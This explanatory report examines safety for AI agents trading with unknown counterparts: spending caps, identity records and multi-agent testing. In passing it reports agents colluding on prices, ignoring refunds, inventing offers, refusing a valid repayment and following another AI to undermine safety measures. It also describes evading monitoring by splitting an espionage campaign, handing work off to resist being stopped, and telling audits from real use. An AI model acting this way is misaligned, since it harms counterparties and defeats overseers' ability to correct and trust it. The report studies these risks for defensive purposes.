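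Leaving agents unhardened is also risky. In tests that simulated users and tools, Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute found one clear case in which Opus 4.8 took part in seriously concerning behaviour that could undermine AI safety measures while following instructions from another AI system.

### Limiting what a stranger can gain

Other controls work even if a stranger fools the model. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold that gives it tools, files and memory. A developer can leave a tool out of the scaffold or have the harness wait for a person's approval before acting. A stranger who persuades the model to send $9,000 still fails if the payment system refuses any transfer above $500.

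Reid and colleagues consider two arrangements for open environments. An organisation can tightly restrict what its agent may do, or it can deploy a general-purpose agent and rely partly on rules and services that many independent bodies maintain. The café chain could choose the first by letting its agent buy only coffee, only from sellers in certain countries and only up to a weekly limit. The agent would then miss a good offer on cups, or have to ask for permission to accept it.

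Having a person approve every order takes a lot of time. If the agent places 300 orders a week and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours a week. Reviewing only the first order from each new supplier might take half an hour, but a patient fraudster can deliver the first order and steal the money for the second. A cap on the total that the agent may owe or prepay to any one supplier limits that loss with little extra work.

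Caps on payments also reduce what an attacker can earn, but they do not deter every attack. If the cap is $50, nobody would spend $200 developing an attack on one café chain, but the same attack could make a large profit if it works on 1,000 buyers that run on the same model.

Most of these limits protect the agent's principal and do little for the people it deals with. A spending cap would not have made Opus 5 pay refunds. TechRepublic recommends instructions that forbid making false claims, coordinating prices and refusing valid refunds, and human review of decisions such as refund denials above a set value. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. But instructions are weaker than a payment limit because they work only if the model follows them. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical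 and illegal" and later proposed it in the same run.

Narrow tasks can also keep an agent from recognising that a plan is harmful, because it sees only a small part of it. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent's work looked acceptable alone, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to connect the pieces. A stranger could likewise hire ten specialised agents from ten companies, none of which would see enough to object.

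Treating every counterpart as untrusted has the fewest drawbacks when the agent checks claims without assuming bad intent. It can read a seller's message as information about what the seller wants, without following any instructions in it, and still answer politely and pay what it owes. In the AI Village, Opus 4.6 went beyond this caution after the theft from its account and refused to repay a genuine creditor.

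### Identities and records

An agent could restrict strangers less if it knew who they were and how they had behaved. Some of the necessary systems exist, but they cover only parts of the problem:

| System | Position in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment networks that let a cardholder authorise an agent | In use, for example with some Australian Mastercard holders | Whether the seller is honest |
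| Identities that a platform gives its own agents | In use | Agents from outside the platform |
| Public registries of agents | In use, but only about 30% of the 96 agents that the AI Village found had a working address | Who is behind an entry, and how it behaves |
| Credentials that link an agent to a verified principal | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials | Whether the principal's agent is competent or honest |
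| Reputation scores that resist false praise from an actor with many names | Proposed; Reid and colleagues know of none in use | How to treat honest newcomers |

Verifying each agent's principal would make it hard for a company that cheats to return under a new name. It would also reduce privacy. If the café chain's agent must show the same credential to every seller, the sellers can share records of what it buys and how much it has paid.

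Even a truthful record can mislead if the agent behind the name changes. Suppose a sales agent runs on Opus 4.8 and builds a year of honest dealings. Its owner then switches to Fable 5, but the name, company and record stay the same. The Vending-Bench results suggest the agent may now invent competing offers. A useful record would therefore include the model and its version, and give older dealings less weight after a change. An owner might not want to reveal this information, since an attacker could also use it to choose which weaknesses to try.

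Records deter bad behaviour only if agents expect consequences. The Vending-Bench simulation includes a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took it into account. In one run it decided that nobody would punish price coordination and went ahead, while in another it declined because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails in one run because it saw no clear penalty. These are single examples of the models' written reasoning and do not measure how much a reputation system would help. But they suggest that a complaints procedure can be useless if it isn't enforced, because a capable agent may notice that complaints have no consequences.

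An agent also needs a usable record of its past dealings. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes. An agent with notes like these may record that a supplier is a fraud and still not find the warning before the next payment.

### Testing with other organisations' agents

A developer cannot learn from any of these measures how its agent will behave among agents that other organisations control. It can test its own agent thoroughly, but it cannot inspect the others or make them take part in a test. Reid and colleagues argue that a single organisation is less able to put controls in place by itself as its agents cross more boundaries, so some controls have to come from shared rules and public infrastructure.

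The number of combinations is also a problem. In a market with 20 different agents, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. If one company updates its agent, the results for 19 pairs and 171 groups of three are out of date. Testing groups of every size would mean covering more than a million combinations, even with only one task.

Anderson argues that testing agents individually is not enough, because safe agents often form unsafe groups. For example, three agents might each stop when told to, but first pass their unfinished work to another so that the user doesn't lose it. The work would then continue even if a person stopped them one at a time. Anderson cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that people may be unable to correct a group of agents even if they can correct each one individually. Anderson also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in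 which organisations of agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone.

Developers did little testing of this kind in the summer of 2026. Anderson wrote in August that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, apart from some basic tests in the Opus 5 card of what agents can do together.

Shared arenas, such as those in the Scaling Trust programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), could fill part of this gap. If several organisations enter separately built agents, each agent meets partners that its developers did not choose. An independent organiser can also keep a complete log of both sides of every encounter, which no single company has in ordinary use. Investigators could then see whether a failed order began with the buyer's misreading or the seller's ambiguous message.

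Companies would have to accept some risks to take part. If a test reveals how to cheat an agent, competitors learn it too, unless the organiser keeps the details private. Developers may tailor their agents to the arena, as teams in the Concordia contest seem to have done with the practice scenarios. The organiser still decides who can enter and what counts as winning. If the arena ranks agents by profit alone, it could reward the same conduct that Vending-Bench does.

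### Measuring agents or whole populations

Cecilia Tilli's proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation would need far fewer tests. It lists 27 properties of agents in five groups: basic motives, understanding of themselves and others, communication and commitments, response to social norms, and strategic skill. Some directly concern strangers, such as what an agent assumes about an unfamiliar counterpart, how well it judges trustworthiness, and how easily others can exploit it.

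Measuring all 27 properties in 20 agents takes 540 assessments, and a new agent adds only 27 more. But researchers can use these measurements to predict an encounter only if they also know how each property affects the outcome. Tilli treats this as a separate line of work, which would have to establish, for example, whether agents that keep promises that go against their interests get better deals or whether others take advantage of them.

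The proposal distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can deceive may rarely do so, and a test of its ability does not measure its tendency. The proposal also distinguishes agents that follow norms to avoid consequences from those that follow them regardless. This distinction fits the difference Andon Labs saw between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5, which a test that recorded only whether each model colluded would have missed.

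Tilli does not label the properties as good or bad, because their effects depend on the setting and on the agent's other properties. For example, Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 but was easier to exploit, so a buyer might like a seller to use it and not want it as their own agent.

Separate tests may also be easier to disguise as ordinary work, although this is getting harder. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time. Anthropic found that the model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from real use, but had more trouble with audits that continued real coding sessions and had working tools. An organisation that has records of its agent's dealings with strangers could build similar audits, for example by continuing a real negotiation from the point where a seller made a doubtful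 claim.

The main objection to relying on separate properties is that they may change depending on which other agents an agent interacts with. Tilli accepts that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. Opus 5 did well in its audit but behaved badly in the market. The audit may have measured the wrong things, or competition may have changed how the model behaved. More tests of the model alone might not show which explanation is right.

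Whole-population tests can reveal a failure without explaining it. Anderson acknowledges, for example, that nobody yet knows how strongly OpenAI's agents influenced each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues found it easy to prevent bad behaviour from spreading between agents in their study, but Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

Tilli suggests using simulations to check predictions from the separate measurements. For instance, before an arena opens, researchers could measure how readily each agent breaks promises and how easily others exploit it, then predict which pairs will reach honest deals. If two agents that keep their promises when tested alone start cheating each other, the researchers know their list is missing something and have a specific pair to study.
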